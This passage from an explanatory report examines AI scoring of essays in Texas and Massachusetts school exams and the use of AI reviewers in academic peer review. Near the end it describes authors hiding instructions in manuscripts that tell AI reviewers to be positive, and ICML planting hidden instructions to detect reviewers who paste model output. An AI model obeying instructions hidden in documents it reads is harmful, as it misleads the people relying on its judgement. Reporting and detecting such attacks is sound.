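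A smaller test between full checks can give early warning. Sunkavalli had every model score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study. The temperature was set to 0 to make each model's answers as repeatable as possible. Within hours, the test showed that the provider had withdrawn Sonnet 4. The newest version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts a temperature setting, so organisers who use it will have to score each essay several times and compare the averages.

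Chauvin and Le Merrer's one-letter test is cheaper still, at an estimated $0.14 a year for hourly checks of one endpoint. But it needs the model's probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter supplied them. Chauvin and Lalanne's method, which they tried on 131 endpoints, needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts for which two replies are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change in the model can change which one it gives. Neither test measures whether essay scores have moved, so a positive result should be followed by re-scoring the anchor set.

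### How many anchors

The organiser compares each anchor's new AI score with its old one and tests whether the average difference is zero. The number of anchors needed is:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (SD of paired differences / shift)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% per check, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a shift of the chosen size. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1,000 and the differences have a standard deviation of 70 points. Detecting a 45-point shift then takes 10.5 × (70/45)², or 26 anchors. With a standard deviation of 60, detecting a 19-point shift takes about 105 anchors.

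These shifts match the two smallest that Sunkavalli measured between model versions. The standard deviation is harder to choose, because it depends on how unevenly the next change will affect different essays. It ranged from 47 to 104 points in Sunkavalli's five comparisons, so a 19-point shift would require between 65 and 315 anchors. An organiser without data from an earlier version change should assume a value near the top of the range, since re-scoring an extra hundred essays that already have human scores costs very little.

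Checking live entries takes more human work. Suppose the gaps between human and AI scores have a standard deviation of 7 points on a scale of 100, and the organiser wants to detect a 2-point change in the average gap. The formula gives 129 newly audited entries if the organiser knows the original average gap exactly, and about 360 if they estimated it from 200 double-scored entries. The organiser of a small contest can't audit that many, so they have to rely mainly on anchors.

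### Repeated checks

A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a weekly check, because the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 weeks would be 64%. Raising the alarm only when the average difference exceeds three standard errors reduces that chance to about 5%. Replacing 1.96 with 3 in the formula raises the number of anchors needed to 45 for the 45-point shift and 183 for the 19-point shift.

A chart with that limit is slow to detect small, lasting shifts. Suppose the weekly average has a standard error of 2 points and the AI becomes 2 points harsher. The chart would take about 44 weeks on average to raise an alarm, while a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart would take about 10, with slightly fewer false alarms. Each week, the organiser subtracts 1 from the number of points by which the AI is harsher than its baseline and adds the result to a running total. The organiser resets the total to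 zero if it goes negative and investigates if it reaches 10. A second total tracks leniency in the same way.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses another method, based on e-values, which measure the evidence for a change and average at most 1 when nothing has changed. The organiser multiplies the e-values from successive checks and raises an alarm if the product reaches 20. If the AI hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however many checks the organiser runs.

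### The Massachusetts essay error

In 2025, Massachusetts had an AI scoring fault that almost no chart of average scores would have caught. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a temporary technical issue affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's school exams. In mid-July, a teacher in Lowell noticed that some preliminary scores didn't fit the students' essays. An assistant superintendent re-rated three of the essays. She found two scores off by 1 and 2 points, and she thought the third essay, which had scored 0 out of 7, deserved a 6.

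The testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays re-scored, and the score distributions of randomly selected batches were reviewed again. The state said the issue was resolved in early August, before families normally receive full reports. It also said the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, which is hard to reconcile with 1,400 essays, an average of nearly ten per district.

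Massachusetts already had people checking the AI's scores. The state's education department (DESE) says that in grades 3 to 8, the AI gives the first score and trained people also score 10% of responses. In grade 10, a person and the AI both score every essay. The assistant superintendent suggested that 10% may be too little. But if the sample was random, people should have scored about 140 of the essays that the AI scored incorrectly.

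A more likely weakness is that the fault was too rare to change any average noticeably. The three errors in Lowell averaged 3 points. If all 1,400 affected essays lost that much, the state average would fall by less than 0.006 points. An anchor set wouldn't have helped much either, because a fault on one essay in 536 has an 83% chance of missing every essay in a set of 100. The organiser needs a separate rule for individual entries, such as investigating every gap of 4 or more points between human and AI scores and having a person read every essay that gets a zero. Even this would fail if the fault occurred after scoring, for example when the contractor transferred the results, and the state hasn't publicly explained what went wrong.

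Good agreement before the switch does not protect against such a fault. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) heard that a pilot had found very high agreement between a scoring engine and expert humans, and that a larger study had since re-scored almost 400,000 responses. The 2025 system may have used a different engine, but a technical fault can affect any engine. Releasing preliminary scores to teachers was a valuable last check because teachers could compare the scores with the essays.

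### Responding to an alarm

The organiser should first pause the release of results and repeat the check. Two independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will both raise a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, and re-scoring the anchors usually takes minutes. If the human auditors' scores on the anchors have changed but the AI's haven't, the auditors need retraining and the organiser can keep the AI's scores.

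If the AI has changed, the organiser then has to find the first affected entry. Suppose the anchor scores were normal on one Monday and wrong on the next. The organiser can have the current AI re-score samples of entries from days in between. The new scores will differ from the originals for entries scored before the change and roughly match them for entries scored after it. Starting with the middle day and halving the period each time narrows seven days to one in three steps.

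This search works only for a single, lasting change. The three changes to Claude Code overlapped and affected different users at different times, so a search like this could have found when one began and missed the others. After an intermittent fault, the organiser should re-score everything since the last clean check.

If the original version is still available, the organiser can restore it and re-score the affected entries. If the provider has withdrawn it, the organiser has to link the new version to the human scores on the anchor set. Within a round, re-scoring the whole comparison set with the new version is then safer. When the earlier round's results are final, linking is usually the only option.

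The organiser should tell everyone whose entry was in the affected period what went wrong, when it happened and whether their score changed. Those who had already received a result also need a new appeal deadline, because they relied on an unreliable score when deciding whether to appeal.

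## Texas school exams: from human graders to hybrid scoring

Texas tests public school students from third grade through high school with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). A student who fails may have to take a remedial class, and the state uses the results to rate every school and district from A to F. Scores therefore have to be comparable across schools and years. In December 2023 the state replaced human graders with software for most written answers, and people now score only a selected share.

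### A new exam, then a new scorer

The exam itself had just changed. From the 2022–23 school year, Texas law limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points, and the state added essays to the reading exams in every grade. The Texas Education Agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update 2024-2025*, a set of slides for educators, also describes changes to the writing task and the rubric. Students now wrote about a passage they had read instead of answering a standalone prompt, and a genuine attempt could get a zero. Under the old rubric, only blank or unscorable essays got zeros, and all others got at least a 2.

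People scored all the written answers in spring 2023. After sending out the results, the agency re-scored the same answers with its scoring engine. According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* (2024), a guide from a regional centre that supports Texas schools, the engine matched human scores at least as often as two humans matched each other.

The study's design was sound because both evaluators scored the same work before any student's result depended on the engine. But outsiders had little chance to check the study before the engine was first used. In *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available* (2024), a letter to districts dated 20 March 2024, the Texas Education Agency announced that it had recently posted the full report. The letter came more than three months after the engine's first use.

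The public also got short notice. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the agency first mentioned automated scoring to legislators in August 2022, announced the switch at a conference and a training session in autumn 2023, and released the details in December, the month it took effect.

The agency switched to hybrid scoring to save money and time. The majority in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), a Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruling on the 2024 school ratings, noted that students wrote about 15.8 million answers in 2024 and that state law gives the agency 21 days to report results. The agency estimated that scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15–20 million a year. It later told The Austin Chronicle that it had hired roughly 15,000 scorers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, for a net saving of about $9.8 million.

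### Why zeros rose

Some districts soon noticed more zeros on essays. The Texas Education Agency let them view zero-scored essays from the December exams, but its *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024) stated that staff would not take rescoring requests at the viewing.

A teacher who compared 2024 with 2022 saw the combined effects of a new question type, a new rubric and a new scorer. Comparing spring 2023 with spring 2024 is fairer because both used the new rubric, but the scorer, the essay question and the students still differed. Humans scored only one spring's exams under the new rubric, so nobody knew how much the share of zeros normally varied from year to year.

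The agency's technical report on spring 2024 helps separate these causes, because people and the engine both scored a random sample of essays. The report lists English I and II, which are high school exams, as grades 9 and 10.

| Share of essays | English I | English II |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros in spring 2023 (human scoring) | 25% | 25% |
| Zeros in spring 2024 (hybrid scoring) | 40% | 31% |
| Zeros from people on the 2024 random sample | 32% | 23% |
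| Zeros from the engine on the same sample | 28% | 21% |
| Automatic zeros in 2024, outside the sample | 12% | 9% |

The engine gave fewer zeros than people did on the same essays. If people had scored every scorable essay in 2024 as they scored the sample, zeros would have made up about 41% of all English I essays and 31% of all English II essays, almost exactly the actual shares. So the engine's own scoring doesn't explain the rise in zeros.

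The automatic zeros might explain a little of the 15-point rise. Under fixed rules, an essay got a zero if it was blank, had fewer than nine words, mostly copied the passage or consisted of the student refusing the task. Human scorers would probably have given most of these essays a zero too, but they might have given some credit to the 3.6% of English I essays in which at least 80% of the text matched the passage, the prompt or the directions. Even if they had given all of that group some credit, it would account for less than 4 points of the rise.

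The agency's explanation is that essay questions vary in difficulty. That is plausible, but the students may also have written worse essays, or the human scorers may have become stricter. Having the 2024 scorers re-score some 2023 essays would have tested the last possibility.

The agency also points out that the English II passing rate stayed at 74%, while the English I rate fell only from 71% to 67%. These rates are weak evidence about essay scoring, because multiple-choice questions account for up to three-quarters of the points.

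### The spring 2024 system, step by step

1. Before the exams, the contractor Cambium Assessment trained a scoring model for each of the 24 written questions in the reading and English exams, using human-scored answers from trials. For the eight essays, those trials dated from 2022. The engine analyses features such as grammar, spelling and paragraphing, along with the meaning of the answer. It is not a chatbot.
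2. After students took the exams in April, fixed rules gave about 10% of the essays an automatic zero. The engine scored the rest.
3. The system sent three kinds of answers to people: a random tenth of those without an automatic zero, answers with unusual vocabulary or unusual scores, and the tenth in which the engine had the least confidence.
4. A few days after the exams closed, Cambium retrained the engine on the human scores that had come back from the random sample, covering 181,572 short answers and 50,209 essays.
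5. The retrained engine re-scored everything and sent any newly flagged answers to people.
6. Where an answer had a human score, that score counted.

The Texas Education Agency reports that this process covered 9,690,388 answers and that people scored 28% of them. Of all answers, 9.6% went to people through random selection, 2.3% because they were unusual and 16.4% because an engine had low confidence in its score. The low-confidence share is above 10% because the original and retrained engines each flagged the answers they scored with the least confidence.

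Retraining makes scores more comparable within a year because the engine learns the standard used by the people scoring the other answers. But the standard can still change between years. If this year's scorers are harsher than last year's, the engine learns to score more harshly too.

The retraining also depended on how quickly people scored essays. Only 2,515 English II essays, about 6% of the random sample for that question, were scored in time, and Cambium set aside 376 of them to test the retrained model. The agency has said it wants human scores back sooner.

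The automatic zeros are the weakest part of the system. According to the technical report on the April 2024 exams, very short, repetitive and copied answers did not go to trained human scorers, although the agency had told districts in its letter of 1 March 2024 that they did. The random sample also excluded these answers, so the agency had no regular check on about 320,000 essay zeros.

The agency did check another rule, which flagged answers with mostly unfamiliar words. Human scorers gave a zero to between 97% and 100% of these answers, depending on the question. Having them score a small random sample of the automatic zeros would have provided the same kind of evidence for the other rules.

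Human scorers continued to grade exams in Spanish, according to a school official quoted by the San Antonio Report. The state offers these exams in grades 3 to 5, so an elementary school's rating can combine scores from human and hybrid grading.

### How closely the engine matched people

The next table shows results on the random sample. The percentages are averages over eight questions of each type, and the ranges show the lowest and highest values for individual questions. As before, a negative SMD means the engine was harsher (the agency uses the opposite sign).

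| Type of answer | Exact agreement, two people | Exact agreement, engine and final human score | Engine's QWK | Engine's SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 0–1 point | 93.9% | 95.7% | 0.86 to 0.96 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Short, 0–2 points | 75.8% | 78.5% | 0.74 to 0.84 | −0.04 to +0.13 |
| Essay, conventions, 0–4 points | – | 57.9% | 0.81 to 0.88 | −0.10 to +0.07 |
| Essay, ideas, 0–6 points | – | 53.8% | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.02 to +0.07 |

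The essay rows have no human comparison because the final score is normally the sum of two people's scores, and there is no second pair of scores to compare it with. On the scale each reader uses, two people gave the same score for ideas on 60% to 69% of essays.

All 24 questions met the agency's criteria on this sample, but Cambium had used about a quarter of the sample's short answers and 15% of its essays to build the retrained engine. One two-point English II question failed on short answers that Cambium had held back. The engine matched the final human score 77.0% of the time, compared with 84.1% agreement between two people, a gap well over the 5.25-point limit. The held-back answers were probably easier to score than average, because most of the retraining data came from answers on which two people had agreed.

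On the full random sample, the gap for this question shrank to 4.6 points, and the question passed. It was the only question that failed for any student group, with gaps of 5.5 points for boys and 5.8 for English learners. On average across questions, the engine's SMD was within 0.05 of zero for every group the agency examined: girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, students from low-income families, and English learners. The agency did not examine results for students with disabilities as a group.

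Results for some individual questions came closer to the limit of 0.15, especially in third grade. On one short answer, the engine was 0.13 too lenient overall and 0.15 too lenient for white students. On essay conventions, it was 0.10 too harsh overall, 0.15 too harsh for white students and 0.08 too harsh for Latino students. Scale compression may explain the difference between the two groups. Human graders gave 16% of the third-grade essays full marks for conventions, while the engine gave them to only 9%, which would hurt white students more if they wrote more of the best essays.

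The essay totals can also hide errors that cancel out. Cambium trained two models for each half of the rubric, one to imitate the first human reader and one the second, and combined their results. For seventh-grade conventions, one model scored 0.09 too low and the other 0.23 too high. The combined score was only 0.07 too high, so it passed.

On low-confidence essays, the engine's exact agreement with human graders ranged from only 27% to 50%, and its QWK on English II conventions was 0.38. The engine also gave the highest and lowest scores less often than human graders did. Human graders gave 18% of the low-confidence English I essays full marks for conventions, while the engine gave full marks to 1%. In sixth grade, human graders gave 41% of the low-confidence essays a zero for ideas, while the engine gave a zero to 17%.

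Students didn't receive these erroneous scores, because human scores replaced them. But the cutoff for low confidence is arbitrary, and the engine is unlikely to become reliable just above it. The agency could show how many serious errors remained by reporting agreement separately for the tenth of answers just above the cutoff.

### Do the appeals show that the engine is harsh?

Districts and parents can ask for a human to rescore a test. The agency charges $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises. It never lowers a score. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives most of the available figures.

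| Sent for rescoring | Number | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 answers | About 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Alpine, a small West Texas district, 2025 | 79 tests | About 37% |
| All of Texas, 2025, by late July | About 21,600 tests | 28% |
| Third grade only, Dallas, 2025 | About 450 tests | 85% |
| Third grade only, all of Texas, 2025 | Not reported | About 70% |

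At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 resubmitted tests received higher scores, and seven students went from failing English to passing.

Even so, the fact that a third of appealed scores rose doesn't show that the engine is harsh. In spring 2024, the engine and people gave different scores to about 45% of essays on each half of the essay rubric. If the engine and a human were equally good and equally severe but disagreed that often, the human would score about 22% of randomly chosen essays higher than the engine and about 22% lower. Because the agency ignores the lower scores, districts would see about 22% of scores rise and none fall.

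The expected share is probably somewhat higher for an essay's total score, because a change in either half of the rubric can raise the total. Districts also don't choose tests to appeal at random. Dallas's unsuccessful appeals in 2025 would have cost about $176,000 at $50 each, so its staff had good reason to pick tests whose scores looked too low.

The statewide figure of 28% is therefore close to what chance disagreement alone would produce. Dallas's 35% and 43% could come from moderately good selection, but a scoring engine that grades slightly too low would produce similar numbers.

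The agency may already have better evidence, since an official told Alpine's superintendent that districts had appealed both human and engine scores. If appeals against human scores succeed just as often, the engine probably isn't the problem. This comparison should use only the human scores from the random sample, because human graders also score the hardest answers, on which any two scorers disagree more often.

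The innocent explanation fits the third-grade results much less well. If scores rose on 85% of Dallas's third-grade tests, they rose on only about 30% of its other tests. The district chose all of these tests under the same rules, so for that explanation to hold, its staff would have had to be far better at spotting underscored work in third grade than in other grades. Third grade also wasn't unusually hard to score in spring 2024, when the engine matched human graders about as often there as in other grades.

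The size of the gains is also surprising. Nearly 40% of Dallas's third-grade submissions rose by at least 4 points out of 10. In the spring 2024 sample, at most 15% of third-grade essays could have had a gap that large in either direction, because such a gap requires a difference of at least 2 points on one half of the rubric. If the gaps were split evenly between too high and too low, no more than about 7% of essays would have been scored at least 4 points too low. To find enough of these essays, Dallas would have had to read a great many and judge them very accurately.

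A fault in the 2025 third-grade scoring therefore seems more likely than selection alone. It probably didn't affect every essay, since the agency says it compares the engine's scores with people's throughout the scoring period and pauses if they diverge. The automatic zeros are one possible source of the fault. In spring 2024 they were most common in third grade, at nearly 16% of essays, and the random sample didn't cover them. It is unclear whether the 2025 exams used the same rules. Alternatively, the people who handled the appeals may have been more lenient than the original scorers. The agency could check for a fault by having people score a random sample of the 2025 third-grade essays, including the automatic zeros, without seeing the first score.

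Paid appeals also distort the comparison between schools. The principal of the Dallas high school said that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50, and he was grateful that the district took the risk for them. Districts that can afford thousands of appeals get some of their unluckily low scores raised, which gives them an advantage over districts that can't. According to The Austin Chronicle, 38 Arlington schools received higher scores in December 2025 after the district's appeals, and some of their ratings rose from F to D.

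### The lawsuit over the 2024 ratings

In August 2024, five school districts sued the state's education commissioner, Mike Morath, to stop the 2024 ratings, and 28 more joined on the morning of the hearing. Among other things, they argued that the scoring engine had made the exam unreliable, so Morath had no authority to base ratings on it. A county judge blocked the ratings in September. On 3 July 2025, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision and dismissed the case.

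The districts' witnesses, who were school administrators, described sudden changes in results that they couldn't explain, such as an eight-point drop in fifth-grade science. They also said that many of the tests they had sent for rescoring came back with higher scores.

The state called members of its technical advisory committee, a panel of testing experts. Andrew Ho of Harvard testified that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement rather than to the scoring system. James Pellegrino, a former professor of psychology and education, said he knew of no evidence that automated scoring was invalid or unreliable. The districts called no testing experts.

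The majority rejected the scoring claim for lack of expert testimony. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that the reliability of a standardised test is a technical question that requires such testimony, so the administrators' doubts didn't count as evidence. He added that some odd results are inevitable among more than 100 million answers. The pandemic might also explain the science scores, since those fifth graders were in first grade when it closed their schools. When a human score on appeal differs from the engine's, the difference doesn't show which score is right.

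Justice April Farris of the Fifteenth Court of Appeals agreed that the ratings should be released but disagreed with dismissing the scoring claim. The districts had repeatedly asked for discovery, the process for demanding evidence from the other side in a lawsuit, and had received none. The county judge ruled less than a month after Morath requested dismissal. Farris thought it unfair to dismiss a claim for lack of expert evidence when the state held the data an expert would need.

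Brister replied that the districts were asking for far too much. He argued that courts should settle a state official's immunity from suit early, and that the request could have led to a search through millions of test answers. He also held that the case would fail however the scoring question was answered, because state law doesn't specify whether people or machines should score the exam and leaves its reliability to independent experts, who had approved it.

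The majority's view of the appeals was correct on the evidence the court had. But even an accurate engine could have made scoring stricter in 2024 than in 2023. The spreadsheets the districts requested included rescoring results from 2021 to 2024, which could have shown whether appeals succeeded more often after the switch. The new rubric would have complicated that comparison, but the data would have been much better evidence than a few surprising results.

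The ruling settles whether Morath could lawfully issue the ratings. It is weak evidence that the engine was accurate, because no other experts with access to the same data had checked the claims of the state's experts.

### The 2026 corrections and a possible replacement

In 2026 the agency gave 27,200 students extra credit after a review of more than 1.6 million exams, and nine schools and five districts received higher ratings. The credit was for short answers, such as a number, word or phrase, that didn't fit the original answer rules. A student who typed "ferst" instead of "first", for example, might now get credit. The agency told The Texas Tribune that the automated scoring engine had scored none of these answers.

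The correction is still a useful model for handling engine errors. Content experts review these entries every year, and the new scores applied to all affected students, who didn't have to appeal or pay a fee.

Texas may also replace the exam itself. State legislators considered whether and how to do so in a special session in summer 2025, and one House bill proposed banning AI from scoring written answers. A ban would change the evaluator again, back to people. If it took effect alongside new questions and a new rubric, the state would again be unable to separate the effects of the new exam from those of the new scorer.

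Texas could avoid this by having both people and the current engine score a random sample of answers in the new exam's first year, and by having people re-score some answers from the old exam's last year.

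## Peer review: adding or substituting AI reviewers

Texas could compare its engine with trained graders who used a common rubric. Peer review, in which researchers judge whether each other's papers should be published, has no comparable standard. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewing the same papers reached different decisions on about 25% of them. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, each would have rejected half of those the other accepted. Nobody can say for certain which committee was right, because the papers have no agreed true score.

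Places are also limited, so a lenient review of one paper can lead to another's rejection. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, accepted 26.6% of its 24,661 submissions in 2026. Each of its 17,886 reviewers had quirks that affected only a few papers, but a single model replacing them would apply the same quirks to every paper.

### Why three copies of a model aren't three reviewers

Suppose the quality of papers has a standard deviation of 1 point, and each reviewer's score contains an error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The typical error in the average of n reviews is:

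error of the average = error of one review × √{[1 + (n − 1) × r] / n}

Here r is the correlation between two reviewers' errors on the same paper. For independent human reviewers r is 0, so averaging three reviews reduces the error from 1.5 to 1.5/√3, or 0.87. Copies of one model make many of the same mistakes. If r is 0.8, averaging three copies' reviews reduces the error only to 1.40, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 1.34.

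The table assumes that the conference accepts a quarter of its papers, that paper quality and reviewer errors follow bell curves, and that the AI is as accurate as one human reviewer and makes mistakes unrelated to the humans' mistakes.

| Reviewers | Error of the average | Share of the best quarter of papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One human or one AI | 1.50 | 51% |
| Three humans | 0.87 | 64% |
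| Two humans and one AI | 0.87 | 64% |
| One human and two copies of the AI | 1.07 | 59% |
| Three copies of the AI | 1.40 | 53% |

In this example, replacing one human reviewer with an AI does not make the panel less accurate, but replacing a second with another copy of the same AI does. A more accurate model could offset this loss, but three copies would match three humans only if the error of a single AI review fell from 1.5 to 0.93.

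The table also leaves out bias that repeats across papers. If the model scores theoretical work too low, it will mark down every theoretical paper, and the authors will face the same bias at the next conference that uses the model.

It is uncertain how far real AI reviewers share the same errors. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. These correlations are between scores, not errors, so some of the 0.49 may come from recognising good work. But if that were the whole explanation, the agents should probably have agreed better with humans too. The agents also repeated themselves across papers. The one built on Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in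 its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the real ICLR reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

Reviews written for real conferences are also becoming more alike. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to list the problems raised in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The problems shared by two reviews rose from 12.0% of the shorter list at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027. A third review added an average of 6.12 new problems in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027.

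Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. AI use probably isn't the only cause, because overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. However, some of those reviewers may have used AI undetected. More overlap isn't always bad, since good reviewers should all notice a fatal flaw, but it does mean that a third review adds less to the first two.

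### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the first full-scale trial of AI reviews on live submissions, run by the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review in the first of two phases, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer.

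Senior committee members could use the AI review when deciding which papers went on to the second phase. Those papers then received more human reviews, and their authors could respond to all the reviews, including the AI's. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) said humans would make every decision.

The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code and search the literature, and it criticised its own draft before writing the final version. It produced all the reviews in under 24 hours for less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

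Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating one human or AI review. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors, 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent hadn't considered, and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. But respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22). In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of novelty and importance.

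About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. Among committee members, 47% said the AI had found problems that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught.

The survey comparison is not direct, because different mixes of respondents rated the human and AI reviews. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they had more reason to resent the human reviews, which carried scores that could get their papers rejected. Still, authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the different mix of respondents probably doesn't explain the AI's advantage.

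Every paper in the pilot got an AI review. This treated all authors alike, but it means the pilot can't show whether the AI reviews changed which papers AAAI accepted. Only 14% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

An AI can also help human reviewers without reviewing the paper. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues tested a system that read each new review and suggested fixes for vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. It didn't see the reviewer's scores or propose new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

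The researchers randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. In 100 comparisons, researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review 89% of the time. They compared only reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions, so the average review must have improved much less.

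The feedback made no significant difference to average score changes, which is the most useful result for comparability. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others. That difference wasn't significant either, but the margin of error is nearly 2 points, so the feedback could still have raised the acceptance rate by about 3 points.

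### What conferences did in 2026

Conferences set very different rules for AI use in peer review in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists CVPR, ECCV and AISTATS among those that banned reviewers from using language models. ICLR allowed them but required disclosure. NeurIPS began a voluntary experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. EMNLP, a language-processing conference, is testing several AI review systems but shows the AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviews. The journal TMLR went furthest and is deploying an AI reviewer to assess whether papers are sound.

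ICML instead offered authors AI feedback before the deadline. It says that a Google tool commented on about 4,500 papers and that reviewers never saw the comments. This avoids mixing evaluators, although authors who use such a tool may gain an advantage over those who don't.

ICML also ran two reviewing policies at the same time. One banned language models completely, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. In its *LLM Policy*, ICML promised that the programme chairs would compensate for any systematic differences between the two.

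To look for such differences, the organisers took papers whose authors accepted either policy, randomly moved 1,686 of them to the ban, and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. The acceptance rates were 27.0% with the ban and 26.5% without it, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale of 1 to 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

### When reviewers switch without saying so

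A conference can end up with a mixture of human and AI judgement without its organisers planning it. This happens when an assigned reviewer gives a paper to a language model and submits the output as their own review. Some papers in the round then get AI judgement and others don't, and neither the authors nor the organisers know which.

Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on the method. The table shows three for ICML reviewers under the ban.

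| Method | What it detects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks in the paper | Reviewers who upload the file and paste the model's output | About 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admit any use | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram, software that detects AI text | AI-written or partly AI-written text | About 48% of reviews |

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains the hidden marks. The organisers put an instruction in each paper that people wouldn't see but a language model would, telling it to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. They put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. But the method misses reviewers who rewrite the output, and the survey misses people who won't admit to breaking the rule. Pangram can mistake human writing for AI writing and the reverse, and it can't distinguish a reviewer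 who asked a model to judge the paper from one who only polished their own sentences. The true share of reviewers who used AI in some way is probably higher than the survey's figure.

Baumann and colleagues report that detection software classified 21% of 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. The conference allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it. Each paper had about four reviews, so if the AI-generated ones were spread at random, about a fifth of papers had at least two, and those reviews could share the same errors.

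The effect on scores seems small so far. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews that found at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. Scores in these reviews were about 0.14 points higher than in human reviews of the same papers, and AI-assisted reviews were associated with a 3.1% higher chance of acceptance. AI may not have caused these differences, since the reviewers who use it may be more generous to begin with.

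ICML's random assignment avoids that problem, but its near-zero result doesn't rule out a difference between AI and human scores. The policies changed the share of reviews with detectable AI text by only about 22 percentage points, because many reviewers broke the ban and others didn't use AI when allowed. If the policies affected scores only through that text, the data would still be consistent with AI reviews that gave scores about a quarter of a point higher than human reviews.

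AI reviewers working without a human can be far more generous than that. In Baumann and colleagues' test, an agent built on GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and one built on Claude gave 6.1, while humans gave 4.3. Reviewers who use AI therefore probably still choose most of their own scores. If they also began to accept the model's score, a paper's chances of acceptance could depend heavily on whether it was assigned one of these reviewers.

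ICML deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had violated the ban. This left some papers short of reviews, so the organisers had to look for replacements partway through the round. ICML also rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. ICLR said it was taking punitive measures against reviewers who broke its rules on disclosure and false claims.

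Punishment alone probably won't solve the problem. In the ICML survey, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy also admitted at least one forbidden use, and many respondents blamed their workload or unclear rules. Some proposed that the conference provide its own model and log its use. Organisers would then know which papers had AI-assisted reviews, at least from reviewers who used the official tool, and could test whether those papers scored differently.

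### Hidden instructions and rewritten papers

In 2025, some authors were found to have put instructions in their manuscripts that were invisible to human readers but told AI reviewers to be positive. These instructions can work because a language model may treat text in a paper as a command. They help an author only when a reviewer gives the file to a model, so undeclared AI reviewing gives dishonest authors an advantage over honest ones. According to Baumann and colleagues, most conferences forbid such instructions and reject papers that contain them.

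Rewriting may be a more lasting problem because it breaks no rule. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper's text and its AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper without human involvement. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, although the research hadn't changed. Some of the gain could reflect clearer writing, which reviewers may reasonably reward. But if authors can raise their scores by revising with feedback from the same model that will judge their papers, the scores will partly reflect whether they used it.

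### The case for AI reviewers

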